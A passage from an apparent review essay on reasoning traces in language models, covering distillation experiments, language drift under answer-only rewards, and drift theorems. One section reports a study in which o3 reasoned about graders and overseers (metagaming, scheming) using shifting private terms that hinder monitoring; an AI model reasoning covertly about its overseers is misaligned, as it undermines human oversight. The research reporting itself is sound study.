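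To try to fix the problem, they let the student write part of a response, had the teacher finish it, and trained the student for one more round on 7,700 of these mixed responses plus 20,000 ordinary ones. Accuracy stayed at 83.3% on AIME24 and rose from 74.2% to 74.8% on AIME25. When the training loss covered only the teacher's part of the mixed responses, the scores fell to 80.8% and 72.3%. This drop is hard to reconcile with the theory, which implies that training on the teacher's continuations of the student's own text should help, because ordinary distillation lacks them. The student was already strong and the amount of extra data was small, so the results don't rule out a serious mismatch, but they give little reason to think that this one lowered the scores much.

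### Tracing each sentence to a source

If the student stops following the teacher's reasoning on new questions, it might go back to writing as it did before distillation. Liu, Yan and colleagues tested this on three public models in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025). DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B learned from DeepSeek's R1 models. LIMO-v2, a larger model built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, learned from only 800 examples by several teachers. Each model answered every AIME24 question 16 times and every GPQA Diamond question eight times.

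Having the teacher write its own continuation after every sentence would have cost too much. The researchers instead took the distilled model's finished text, split it into sentences, and computed how probable each sentence was under the distilled model, the teacher, and the original student, meaning the student before distillation. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a sentence doesn't score lower just for being long. They then applied these rules in order:

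1. A sentence is shared if all three probabilities lie within α of one another.
2. Otherwise, it is teacher-originated if the teacher's probability exceeds the original student's by more than β.
3. Otherwise, it is student-originated if the original student's probability exceeds the teacher's by more than β.
4. Any remaining sentence is boosted. The teacher and the original student roughly agree on it, and the distilled model usually gives it a higher probability than either.

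Here are invented probabilities for the sentence "Let me check."

| Token | Teacher | Original student | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| me | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| check | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| . | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Geometric mean | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.15, the sentence isn't shared, because the original student's probability differs from the other two models' by much more than α. The teacher's probability exceeds the original student's by more than 0.2, which is above β, so the sentence is teacher-originated. The teacher and the original student differ only on the first word. The original student could already finish the sentence, and distillation made it more likely to start with "Let". If the original student had given "Let" a probability of 0.35, its mean would have been 0.62, within β of the teacher's and 0.11 below the distilled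 model's, and the same sentence would count as boosted.

Liu and colleagues set α at 0.1 after asking ten people which gaps on a chart looked negligible. They chose β separately for each model and test, between 0.1 and 0.2, to keep the categories from overlapping. This choice makes the categories look somewhat more distinct than they are, although the differences between correct and incorrect answers stayed in the same direction when they varied β. Because the rule subtracts probabilities, it also misses large ratios between small probabilities. A sentence with probabilities of 0.09 under the teacher, 0.001 under the original student and 0.08 under the distilled model would count as shared, even though the teacher's probability is 90 times the original student's.

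On both tests, an average of more than 70% of the sentences at a given position were either teacher-originated or boosted, so the distilled models had not simply reverted to their original behavior. Teacher-originated sentences were most common near the start of a trace, where the model restates the problem and plans, partly because the original student rarely produces the marker that opens the reasoning. But boosted sentences became common within a few steps.

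Past about 4,000 tokens, almost all the sentences in DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B's output were classified as teacher-originated. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the original student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could only handle about 4,000 tokens of text. Beyond that point, the student's probabilities are a poor guide to its habits, and nearly any sensible sentence would look as if it came from the teacher. The other two models had students that could handle longer text, and they did not show this increase.

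They also labelled what the sentences did. Most shared sentences carried out a step of the solution. The student-originated sentences included some checking and changes of approach, and the boosted sentences included more. So distillation had strengthened some of the student's existing habits, as reinforcement learning did in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments with Qwen.

### Do the teacher's sentences help?

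In the two smaller models, teacher-originated sentences were more common in correct answers, and boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones. In LIMO-v2, correct answers had more teacher-originated sentences early on and more boosted sentences later. Liu and colleagues conclude that distillation brings out patterns already present in the student, some useful and some not. They suggest that a bigger model has better patterns to bring out. LIMO-v2 also differs from the others in its teachers and its tiny training set, so the comparison can't show that model size is responsible.

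The association with correct answers has a simpler explanation than imitation. A strong teacher gives a correct step a higher probability than a weak student does, whoever wrote it, so a correct calculation can count as teacher-originated because it is correct. Sentence position also complicates the comparison, because correct answers tend to be shorter, as Yan and colleagues note. The hundredth sentence may belong to the conclusion in a correct answer but fall partway through the reasoning in a wrong one. Yan and colleagues found much the same pattern in a model of their own, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the two papers share several authors and a method.

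Scoring a distilled model against the wrong teacher gives better evidence that these sentences come from the teacher. When Liu and colleagues scored a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as if gpt-oss had been its teacher, the share of sentences classed as teacher-originated fell and the share classed as student-originated rose. If the classification reflected only a general preference for correct steps, we would not expect this change unless gpt-oss were worse at identifying them.

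They also trained a student on traces chosen for their many teacher-originated sentences, and compared the probabilities that student and teacher gave to the same sentences. The gap was smaller on the student's own test answers than on the teacher's training traces. This can still be consistent with accumulating departures, because the teacher's probability for each sentence depended on everything the student had written before it. If the student had already departed from the teacher's usual reasoning, the two models may have given similar probabilities to the next sentence even though the teacher was unlikely to have made that departure itself. Small gaps also add up. A difference of 0.01 nats per token becomes 100 nats over 10,000 tokens.

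### Which features carry over

Word choice seems to carry over easily from teacher to student. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) counted words in answers to AIME 2024 problems and found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions about as often as R1 did. The paper compares bar charts of selected words, so it doesn't show whether the student used them at the same points in its reasoning.

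The relation between trace length and problem difficulty carries over less well, according to *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026). The experimenters correlated the logarithm of trace length with the time people needed for the same problems, much as Hu and Wang did for gpt-oss. Among the 14 models tested, the correlation was 0.64 for the teachers and markedly weaker for the distilled students, although the students also wrote long traces. The comparison with the students before distillation is less reliable, because the experimenters counted the whole response for those models and only the reasoning for the others.

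*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* compared Qwen models with their fine-tuned versions using a crosscoder, a tool that finds patterns of internal activity across two models. Some patterns related to reasoning appeared only in the distilled models, and the researchers could use these to push a model towards longer or more direct thinking. This suggests that distillation can add new internal patterns as well as make existing habits more frequent.

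Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tested whether a student comes to attend to the same sentences as its teacher. When a language model processes a token, its attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier part of the text. A few heads concentrate on a handful of sentences, often ones that set out a plan or express doubt. The researchers found these heads in both models and scored each sentence by the attention it received through them from later text. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, itself a distilled model, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Both read the same 128 teacher traces from each of two tests, the mathematics set MATH and the general-knowledge set MMLU:

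| Agreement with the teacher | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, ranking of all sentences | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| MATH, overlap of top five | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| MMLU, ranking of all sentences | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| MMLU, overlap of top five | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Spearman correlation measures how closely the rankings agree, where 1 means an identical order. The overlap is the number of sentences in both top fives divided by the number in at least one. On MATH, a rise in overlap from 0.33 to 0.41 means the top fives go from sharing about two and a half sentences to nearly three.

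Most of the agreement was there before the student was trained on any traces, so largely the same sentences were already important in two language models from different companies. The increase might come from this teacher's traces in particular, or from training on any long mathematical text. Fine-tuning a Llama model on another teacher's traces would help separate these explanations. Hartman and colleagues report that students learned less from the teacher's traces when important sentences were deleted, which suggests that those sentences matter in training.

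### Form against content

Experimenters damage one part of a trace and keep the rest to find out what a student model needs from it. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) identified recurring words and structures in successful traces and built synthetic traces that reproduced them. Models trained on the synthetic traces did about as well as models trained on real ones, and performance improved even when the synthetic traces led to a wrong answer. Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns.

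Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested the effects of a reasoning trace's wording and structure separately. They trained their main student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 17,000 long traces. Traces with wrong answers or corrupted digits still produced large gains, and a student trained on wrong-answer traces was only 3.2% less accurate than one trained on correct ones. Removing typical reasoning keywords also made little difference. Shuffling or deleting steps reduced accuracy much more, and in some cases left the student worse than before training.

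These results are consistent with each other if the order of the steps accounts for most of the student's improvement. Lippmann and Yang's synthetic traces kept both the typical phrases and the typical structure, so their success doesn't show that the phrases were necessary, and the keyword test suggests that they weren't. A student could therefore learn to write "wait" wherever its teacher would and gain little from the word itself.

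However, the experiments don't cleanly separate form from content. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may contain dozens of correct steps and only one mistake. The method is still visible in a trace with corrupted digits. Shuffling a trace leaves its numbers unchanged, but results are then used before they are derived, which damages the reasoning as much as the form. The experiments show that a student can learn from traces with many false details, but not that it could learn from a well-formed trace with no sensible mathematics in it.

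Content matters more when a model uses a finished trace to answer a question than when it trains on traces. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial traces, either their own or another model's, and attributed the resulting gains mainly to relevant content rather than a general reasoning style. When Carlon and colleagues substituted a trace from a different question, scores fell below those for random tokens, which also suggests that content matters. These findings are compatible with the training results because a model can copy a wrong number from the prompt straight into its answer, whereas thousands of training examples contain different wrong numbers but share a method.

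### Rewriting traces in a familiar style

If the exact wording matters so little, a developer might rewrite the teacher's traces in a style that is easier for the student to learn. Wang (2026) tried this in *TraceForge*, with Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, as the teacher and Qwen3.5-9B-Base as the student. Wang first trained a generator on 10,000 conversations with a stronger Qwen model. The generator learned to write the missing trace from the conversation and the final answer. A second model, the critic, learned to tell real Qwen traces from generated ones, and Wang then trained the two against each other. The generator was given Fable 5's answers and wrote Qwen-style reasoning that led to them.

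Wang then trained one student on 5,000 coding examples with Fable 5's own traces and another on the same questions and answers with the rewritten traces. Accuracy on two programming tests, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Training steps | HumanEval+, original | HumanEval+, rewritten | MBPP+, original | MBPP+, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 52.4 | 58.5 | 42.9 | 53.4 |
| 600 | 66.5 | 56.1 | 52.1 | 56.3 |
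| 900 | 61.6 | 66.5 | 57.4 | 59.5 |
| 1,200 | 33.5 | 67.1 | 43.7 | 58.2 |
| 1,600 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 52.4 | 59.5 |

At the end of training, the student trained on the rewritten traces scored 3.7 points higher on HumanEval+ and 7.1 points higher on MBPP+ than the student trained on the originals. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the lead there is six problems. Wang ran each condition once, and the student trained on the original traces lost half its HumanEval+ score between two checkpoints and then recovered it. Comparing each student at its best checkpoint cuts the lead to about two points on each test. The rewritten traces seem to have made training steadier, but confirming this would take several runs.

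Wang suspects that the familiar style made the traces easier to learn from, but acknowledges that the comparison doesn't separate style from other differences between the pipelines. The generator knew the answer in advance, so its traces may have been more direct. The critic also picked the best of several candidates, while the original traces weren't selected this way. Wang describes the published Fable 5 traces as real reasoning, but writes that the strongest models now return only an answer or a short summary. If the published traces were summaries, the rewriting would have filled in missing steps as well as changing the style.

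Another of Wang's students was trained on both traces and answers from the stronger Qwen model, which wrote in the family's own style. It scored 47.0% and 24.6%, far behind the other two. The answers differed too, so this doesn't refute the idea that a familiar style helps, but it does show that the style couldn't make up for whatever else was wrong with that data.

*The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports a similar effect in mathematics. Small models learned less from a stronger model's polished solutions than from their own, even though the polished solutions received higher quality scores. The paper's explanation is again that the stronger model's style was harder to learn.

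### Can the student continue the teacher's trace?

A developer can test whether a trace suits a student before any training. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct trace and had it write four continuations from each point. Their measure, prefix recovery, is the share of the 12 continuations that reached the right answer. Roytburg and colleagues measured legibility in much the same way.

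Over 1,000 traces, average recovery was 71.0% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for one with 4 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of continuations completed rose from 94.0% to 99.1% in a group of traces labelled robust, and from 48.0% to 84.8% in a group labelled fragile. So a correct trace can be of little use to one student model but easy for another to follow, even within one model family.

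Two features of the test make the results harder to interpret. First, it has no condition in which the student sees none of the trace, so a high score may mean that the student could have solved the problem alone. Second, the fragile group consists of traces on which the smallest model did poorly. With only 12 continuations per trace, some traces will have ended up in that group by bad luck and would have scored better on a second try by a model of any size. The gap between the groups would therefore have shrunk somewhat even if larger models had no special advantage on these traces.

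Li, Guo and colleagues connect recovery to a form of distillation that uses the teacher's probabilities and puts the student first in the divergence, D(S||T). This penalizes the student for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The 0.6-billion-parameter student gained 4.3 points on a mathematics test and 3.7 on HumanEval, a programming test. The 4-billion-parameter student gained nothing on the mathematics test and 1.8 points on HumanEval, or three of its 164 problems. The pattern fits the claim that small students benefit most from the extra information, though the programming gains amount to very few problems.

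### Familiar traces or informative ones

Prefix recovery and Wang's results suggest choosing traces that the student can easily continue. Liu and colleagues had success with nearly the opposite rule. For each question, they compared several responses from the same teacher and kept the one with the most teacher-originated sentences, those to which the teacher assigned a much higher probability than the student did. When DeepSeek-R1 taught Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 58.7% with this rule, 56.2% with a random choice, and 55.1% with the response to which the student assigned the highest probability.

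Length accounts for much of that gain. A longer response has room for more teacher-originated sentences, and choosing the longest response gave 57.9%. That leaves 0.8 points for the teacher-originated sentences themselves. In three other combinations of teacher and student, Liu and colleagues' rule beat random choice by 1.7 to 2.4 points. Choosing the most probable response did slightly worse than random in one of these combinations and slightly better in the other two.

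Zhu and colleagues offer a compromise in which they find the first wrong step in a student's attempt, have the teacher write several corrections from there, and choose the one whose first eight sentences the student assigns the highest probability. The correction addresses something the student got wrong, and the selection considers only the part where the student has to change course. Two students, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, had higher average accuracy on five mathematics tests with this method than with any other approach that Zhu and colleagues compared.

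A sentence can be improbable for a student because its phrasing is odd or because it contains an idea the student would have missed. Any score based on the student's probabilities, including Liu and colleagues', counts both. Wang's rewriting is meant to replace the phrasing and keep the answer, so it could improve a trace that Liu and colleagues' rule would also select. The student's size may also matter, since Li, Guo and colleagues found the most trouble with correct traces in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, while Liu and colleagues trained students of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

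## First explanation: rewarding only the answer lets the language drift

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a trace in plain English and a trace in private jargon receive the same reward if both reach the correct answer. Training can then cause language drift, in which the model's wording, and even the meanings of its words, move away from the human language it learned in pretraining.

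### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example is R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese, which DeepSeek reported in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the base model, which had learned several languages in pretraining, mainly these two. The reward did not discourage mixing them.

With the language reward that DeepSeek-AI added for the full R1, correct attempts can earn different rewards. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question are correct. If only the answer counts, they all earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With the language reward, an attempt with a tenth of its words in Chinese scores 0.1 less than one entirely in English, so training favours the English one.

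Sullivan and Koller cite the drop in performance under this reward as evidence that regulating language is harmful. But DeepSeek-AI measured that drop on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, not on R1-Zero. Without the language reward, the model's language consistency gradually declined during reinforcement learning, even though it had started from curated traces. With the reward, consistency held steady, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites another experiment with a small model, in which an answer-only reward drove language consistency to zero and adding a consistency term restored it with no loss of accuracy. These experiments are good evidence that language can drift when consistency isn't rewarded, but only weak evidence that preventing the drift greatly reduces performance.

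Mixing languages is also a mild kind of drift, if it is drift at all. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people do it too. Someone who reads both languages could follow a mixed trace, but not a trace whose words have changed meaning.

### How an unrewarded style can move

A reward that ignores style doesn't push the style in any direction, so it isn't obvious why the style should move. Chance is one reason. Take a model that writes some of its attempts in notes and the rest in sentences, and is right equally often in both. As in the earlier example, four correct attempts out of 16 give advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. An attempt in notes has a one in four chance of being correct, so its expected advantage is

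0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58 ≈ 0.

On average, then, training doesn't change the share of attempts written in notes. But if a group has three attempts in notes and two happen to be correct, the three advantages add up to 2.9 and notes become more probable. If all three are wrong, the sum is −1.7 and notes become less probable. Later groups are as likely to continue the change as to reverse it, so the style drifts, and two runs that start from the same model can end up with different styles.

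A model's writing style changes faster when it affects whether the answer is correct. If a model writing in full sentences often reaches the token limit before it answers, notes will lead to correct answers more often and training will favour them. Training will also favour a private abbreviation that helps the model keep track of a long problem. Useless words can survive too if they do no harm, as in the forum experiments, where stray words accumulated at high temperature while accuracy held up.

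### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller try to make the argument exact. Let H be the distribution of traces and answers that people would produce for a prompt x, and M the model's distribution. They define language drift as the average divergence over prompts that people write:

LD(M) = average over x of D(H(·|x) || M(·|x)).

They assume that texts have a maximum length, and that the starting model, the training data and H each give every possible text a probability above zero. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They count any sequence of models as a reinforcement learning run if its expected reward never falls, and as a supervised run if its average loss on the training data never rises.

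The first theorem says that drift under reinforcement learning has no upper limit:

sup LD(M_n) = ∞,

where sup, the supremum, is the least upper bound over all such sequences. The proof constructs a model M* that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. It then mixes M* with the starting model M_0:

M_n = M_0/(n+1) + M* · n/(n+1).

As n grows, the reward rises or stays level because M* always gives the best answer. Meanwhile, the probability of every ordinary trace falls towards zero and the divergence grows without limit.

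The second theorem says that every supervised run has a finite limit γ, so that LD(M_n) ≤ γ. For a training distribution T, the divergence splits into two parts:

D(H||M) = D(H||T) + average under H of ln(T/M).

The first part doesn't change during training. The second can't grow indefinitely, because a model that gave almost no probability to the text in T would have a higher loss than the model it started from.

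The third theorem concerns the price of preventing drift. For any limit ε on drift, there is a looser limit δ that allows a higher reward:

max reward with LD ≤ δ > max reward with LD ≤ ε.

This is because the highest possible reward requires giving the best answer with probability 1 and every other answer with probability 0. People sometimes give other answers, so the divergence from people is then infinite.

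### What the theorems leave open

A proof that training permits unlimited drift doesn't show that drift occurs. A similar proof would show that reinforcement learning permits a model to write every trace in rhyme. An actual run also couldn't easily follow the path in the proof, because training only reinforces text the model has sampled, and a model that starts out writing English will almost never sample the least human trace possible. Sullivan and Koller accept the general point, writing that this kind of training provides a setting for drift but "does not in itself *cause*" it.

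Their measure also rises when a model merely becomes more certain. Suppose people split evenly between two plain-English traces, and the model writes one of them 99.9% of the time and the other 0.1%. Then

D(H||M) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.999) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.001) ≈ 2.8 nats,

though every sentence is ordinary. If the rarer trace falls to one in a million, the divergence reaches 6.2 nats. There is no limit to this, and no strange word ever appears.

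The measure also penalizes gibberish only lightly. Because H comes first, it averages over what people write, so text that only the model writes has little effect on the score. A model that writes like a person nine times out of ten and produces gibberish the tenth time scores ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats. By this measure, it has drifted far less than the fluent but repetitive model.

Both problems affect the third theorem. Sullivan and Koller concede that its divergence can come entirely from the answers, with no change in the traces. They argue that this still counts as language drift. Their example is a problem so hard that people nearly always get it wrong. If a model kept writing people's mistaken traces but followed them with correct answers, the traces would have to mean something new.

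That reply doesn't cover problems that some people can solve. Suppose people solve a problem 10% of the time, and a model solves it 99.9% of the time by writing the same correct solutions in the same proportions. The divergence is about 5.9 nats, but anyone who could follow the human solutions could follow the model's. The theorem also compares all possible models, regardless of how they were trained, so it isn't specific to reinforcement learning. It leaves open how much accuracy a model would lose under a given limit on drift, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge.

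The second theorem offers less protection than it seems to, because γ includes the distance between human language and the training data. Suppose people write full sentences 99% of the time and notes 1% of the time, while a teacher model does the reverse. A student that starts out writing like people and ends up copying the teacher perfectly goes from zero drift to

0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats.

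Supervised fine-tuning trains a student model to imitate its examples. If those examples came from a model whose language had already drifted, the student learns the drifted language, and its training loss can fall throughout. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular supervised run may drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

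Rewarding only the answer allows drift but doesn't explain when it happens. Sullivan and Koller propose that it depends on whether the task is new to the model. Earlier research suggests that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, often by making existing behaviour more frequent. The model's language is therefore unlikely to change much if it can already solve the task, but new ways of using language may develop as a side effect if it has to discover new behaviour.

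They tested this with three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They trained each model five times with a variant of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning method and five times on the dataset's written solutions. To compare runs of similar accuracy, they also selected earlier checkpoints from the better-scoring method. To measure legibility, they ran their guessing test on partial traces with three other small models as guessers. In a second test, the guessers were the other four runs of the same model and training method.

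| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Correct before training, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| After reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to other models, difference | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to sibling runs, difference | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

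The differences in the last two rows are the reinforcement learning value minus the supervised fine-tuning value at matched accuracy. They summarize the whole curve, from no trace to nine-tenths of the trace, so they aren't percentages.

The two rows for accuracy before training show how familiar the task was. After answering, the base models went on to invent further questions, and the scoring program took the last answer it found. Qwen often answered correctly at first, but the program scored a later answer instead. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had far fewer correct answers that the scoring missed, and their traces, unlike Qwen's, became less legible than those of the supervised runs.

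This pattern fits the hypothesis, but every model had the same task, so familiarity varied only with the model. Only Qwen was very familiar with the task, and it also differs from the other two models in pretraining data, size and final accuracy. A cleaner test would give one model both a familiar and an unfamiliar task.

The comparison also lacks a baseline from before training. A negative difference could mean that reinforcement learning made the traces harder to follow, or that supervised fine-tuning made them easier by teaching the tidy layout of the GSM8K solutions. The order of steps in a trace also affects the result. In a problem about DVD sales, the supervised Llama model calculates from its first line, while the reinforcement-trained one first restates that there are eight customers and three bought one DVD each. A guesser who sees only the first third of that trace sees less of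 the calculation, even though the sentences are ordinary English.

Later, the same trace gives the "total number of customers who bought 2 DVDs" as 2 × 2 = 4, although there were only two such customers, who bought four DVDs between them. The next step correctly adds the 4 to a total of DVDs, so the phrase seems to mean DVDs sold. In another trace, "2 fewer jewels than Aaron" becomes 2 − 25 = 23, which reverses the subtraction but gives the right result. Sullivan and Koller present such cases as anecdotes. The cases seem to be better evidence of drift in meaning than the legibility scores, and it would be useful to count them across all the runs.

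The scores from sibling runs suggest that separate runs drift in different directions. Llama and Gemma runs trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following one another's reasoning than supervised runs were, as would happen if each run drifted by chance. If this holds for large models, a company couldn't rely on a second copy trained on the same tasks to read the first one's reasoning. However, some gap would appear even if reinforcement learning had changed nothing, because supervised runs all imitate the same solutions and are therefore easy for one another to follow. Qwen's reinforcement-trained runs followed one another's reasoning better than its supervised runs did, so outcome rewards alone don't make runs diverge.

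### Limiting drift without losing accuracy

Sullivan and Koller report no experiment on their third theorem. The closest practical test comes from Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), who trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The model writes each attempt together with a frozen copy of itself from before training, and a coin flip at every word boundary decides which of the two writes the next word. A program checks the final answer, and the model is trained only on the words it wrote. The reward still depends only on the answer, but the model now earns it more often if the frozen copy can continue from what it writes.

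The resulting model was about as accurate on its own as one trained in the ordinary way. Jiao and colleagues then had each model alternate with the original, one reasoning step at a time, and counted the problems solved in at least one of four attempts. The tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score, and the ordinary one kept 94.3%. The tandem-trained model's text was also slightly easier for the original model to predict, with an average loss of 0.118 nats per token against 0.129 for the ordinary model's text. On AIME problems, there was no difference.

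So one model can stay closer to its original wording than another and be just as accurate. This doesn't contradict the third theorem, which is about the highest reward any model could reach, but it weakens the practical conclusion that limiting drift must reduce performance. However, Jiao and colleagues measured distance from the starting model, not from human language, and neither model had moved very far. A direct penalty for diverging from the original model did not give the same combination of accuracy and compatibility, which suggests that the method of limiting drift matters.

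### The vocabulary of o3

The strongest evidence from a large commercial model concerns o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. In a study of scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend, Bronson Schoen and colleagues compared word frequencies in o3's traces with those in general web text. "Overshadow" was up to about 60,000 times as common in the traces. Rare words reach such high ratios most easily, but the difference would still be obvious to a reader. If a word appeared once in ten million words of web text, a ratio of 60,000 would mean six uses in every thousand words of the traces. The odd words were more common on science questions than in the scheming tests, so the subject of the tests doesn't explain them.

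A frequency count on a finished model can't show which stage of training produced the words. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined earlier checkpoints from part of o3's reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. They were studying metagaming, their term for reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when the task itself doesn't mention it.

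Early in this period, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to graders or overseers outside the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that the same term changed meaning during training. They spotted these words only through extensive manual review, as the words look less strange than "overshadow". The model also came to use "Redwood", an AI safety research organisation, for various things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. Across five tests, it used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

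These checkpoints come from one model in a single stage of training, so they are better evidence than a comparison between finished models. Pretraining alone can't explain a change that happened after it. Longer traces don't explain the rise in metagaming either, since metagaming increased in one test while trace length stayed roughly constant.

But some of the apparent change in meaning may be a change of subject. A model that reasons about graders more often will also use its words for graders more often, and "watchers" is a natural English word for people who are watching. "Aggregator" is harder to explain this way. To tell a change of meaning from a change of subject, one would have to check whether the model used a different word for the same grader earlier in training. The study shows that the vocabulary shifted during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't list every term in the reward,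 so it doesn't show that an answer-only reward caused the shift.

### Before and after safety training

The final version of o3 sometimes repeats strings of odd words such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Schoen expected to find these in the earlier checkpoints too, but they were much rarer there. He now thinks most of the repetition comes from safety training, which includes supervised fine-tuning on traces. He attributes the gradual changes in meaning to the earlier reinforcement learning.

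The odd words were already present before safety training. A forum discussion of the study, *metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, includes a passage in which the model works out whether a test is meant to detect cunning. A reader can follow the reasoning, but the phrase "overshadow parted illusions" interrupts it without adding anything a reader can identify. Safety training may therefore have amplified an existing habit. OpenAI has released only a few traces from before safety training and no count of repeated strings at each stage, so outsiders can't check how large the change was.

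If Schoen is right about the timing, o3's worst text appeared after a stage that trained on traces directly. This counts against reading the second theorem to mean that supervised fine-tuning keeps language ordinary. It is compatible with the theorem, since γ may be large and the safety examples may already have contained odd language. Safety training can also include reinforcement learning, and without a checkpoint between the supervised and reinforcement learning parts, nobody can tell which one increased the repetition.

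The earlier traces were hard to interpret even without the repetition. According to the forum discussion, they wander so much and rely so heavily on the model's own vocabulary that a reader can find support in them for several incompatible explanations of the model's actions. For someone monitoring a model, this may be worse than obvious gibberish, which at least shows that something is wrong.

### The case for drift by default

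Schoen argues from this evidence that reinforcement learning on outcomes will normally change what a model's words mean unless developers act to prevent it. He thinks the traces become more like private notes, which the writer has no reason to keep readable for others. He doesn't claim that models invent whole new languages or that repeated nonsense is useful.

He also cites a Meta report on one of its coding models. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in reinforcement learning, but it could increase later, especially in long software tasks, when some attempts containing it succeeded and training reinforced them. This supports the mechanism in a model unrelated to OpenAI's. It also shows that the reward can keep the language readable as long as unreadable text leads to more wrong answers.

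A more recent example is less clear. Jiao and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, uses an algebraic shorthand it invented to plan its moves in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. The shorthand is new language in some sense, but people also invent notation for hard problems, and good notation can be easier to follow than prose. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the shorthand came from answer rewards, a length penalty or training examples.

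Many reasoning models write fairly ordinary English, which is the main difficulty for Schoen's position. He replies that their developers probably pushed the traces toward readable English, deliberately or by accident, for example by training on earlier traces that had already been cleaned up. This is plausible, and DeepSeek-AI did train R1 on cleaned-up traces. But companies rarely disclose enough to confirm it, and if we assume that the developers of every readable model intervened, no observation of a finished model could count against the claim that the language drifts by default.

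Open training runs offer a fairer test because anyone can check that the reward ignored wording. Sullivan and Koller rewarded only the answer, and Qwen's traces stayed as legible as those of its supervised counterpart, while Llama's and Gemma's did not. So a model that could already do much of the task did not drift by default. Schoen's claim concerns much longer training on much harder problems, where a model is more likely to need behaviour it doesn't yet have. No public experiment has compared answer-only training with a readable-language control at that scale.

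## Second explanation: the style is inherited from human notes and earlier models

A model may already be able to write in a clipped or peculiar style before reinforcement learning starts. It could have learned the style from people's working notes in pretraining, or from an earlier model's traces in midtraining or fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning would then only make the style more common.

This is plausible because training can only reinforce text that the model produces. Suppose a model writes human-style notes in one attempt out of 100, and a particular invented code in one out of a billion. If training covers 10,000 questions with 16 attempts each, the model will write notes about 1,600 times, while the chance that the code appears even once is about one in 6,000. If shorter traces earn more reward, training will reinforce the notes long before the code. However, this calculation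 assumes that the code has to appear all at once, and a language can also change in small steps that are each fairly likely.

### Clipped notes in DeepSeek-V3.2

In 2026 the blogger 1a3orn looked for the beginnings of a new language in the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model. The model was given logic puzzles about the order of several events, with each event named after an animal. New puzzles of this kind are easy to generate, so the model had almost certainly not seen these before, but they require a narrow kind of reasoning.

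The traces began in mostly complete sentences, but later the model wrote in fragments, leaving out verbs and spaces. 1a3orn measured the change by counting forms of "to be", which became rarer as a trace went on, and punctuation marks with no space after them, as in "1,2,3,4", which became more common. The model also occasionally used a Chinese word that fitted the sentence, such as 至少 ("at least").

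DeepSeek's paper on the model lists a length penalty among the training rewards. This seems to explain the terseness, because penalizing every extra token encourages the model to leave out words.

The length penalty doesn't explain why the end of a trace is terser than the beginning, because it applies equally to every token and should shorten the whole trace. The content may account for part of the difference, since a solver usually restates the rules first and lists cases later, and lists need fewer verbs. The model may also be imitating its own recent text, so that a few clipped lines lead to more. Finally, only long traces have a late part. If harder puzzles produce traces that are both longer and terser from the start, later text would be terser on average even if the style never changed within a single trace.

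### Abbreviations that save no tokens

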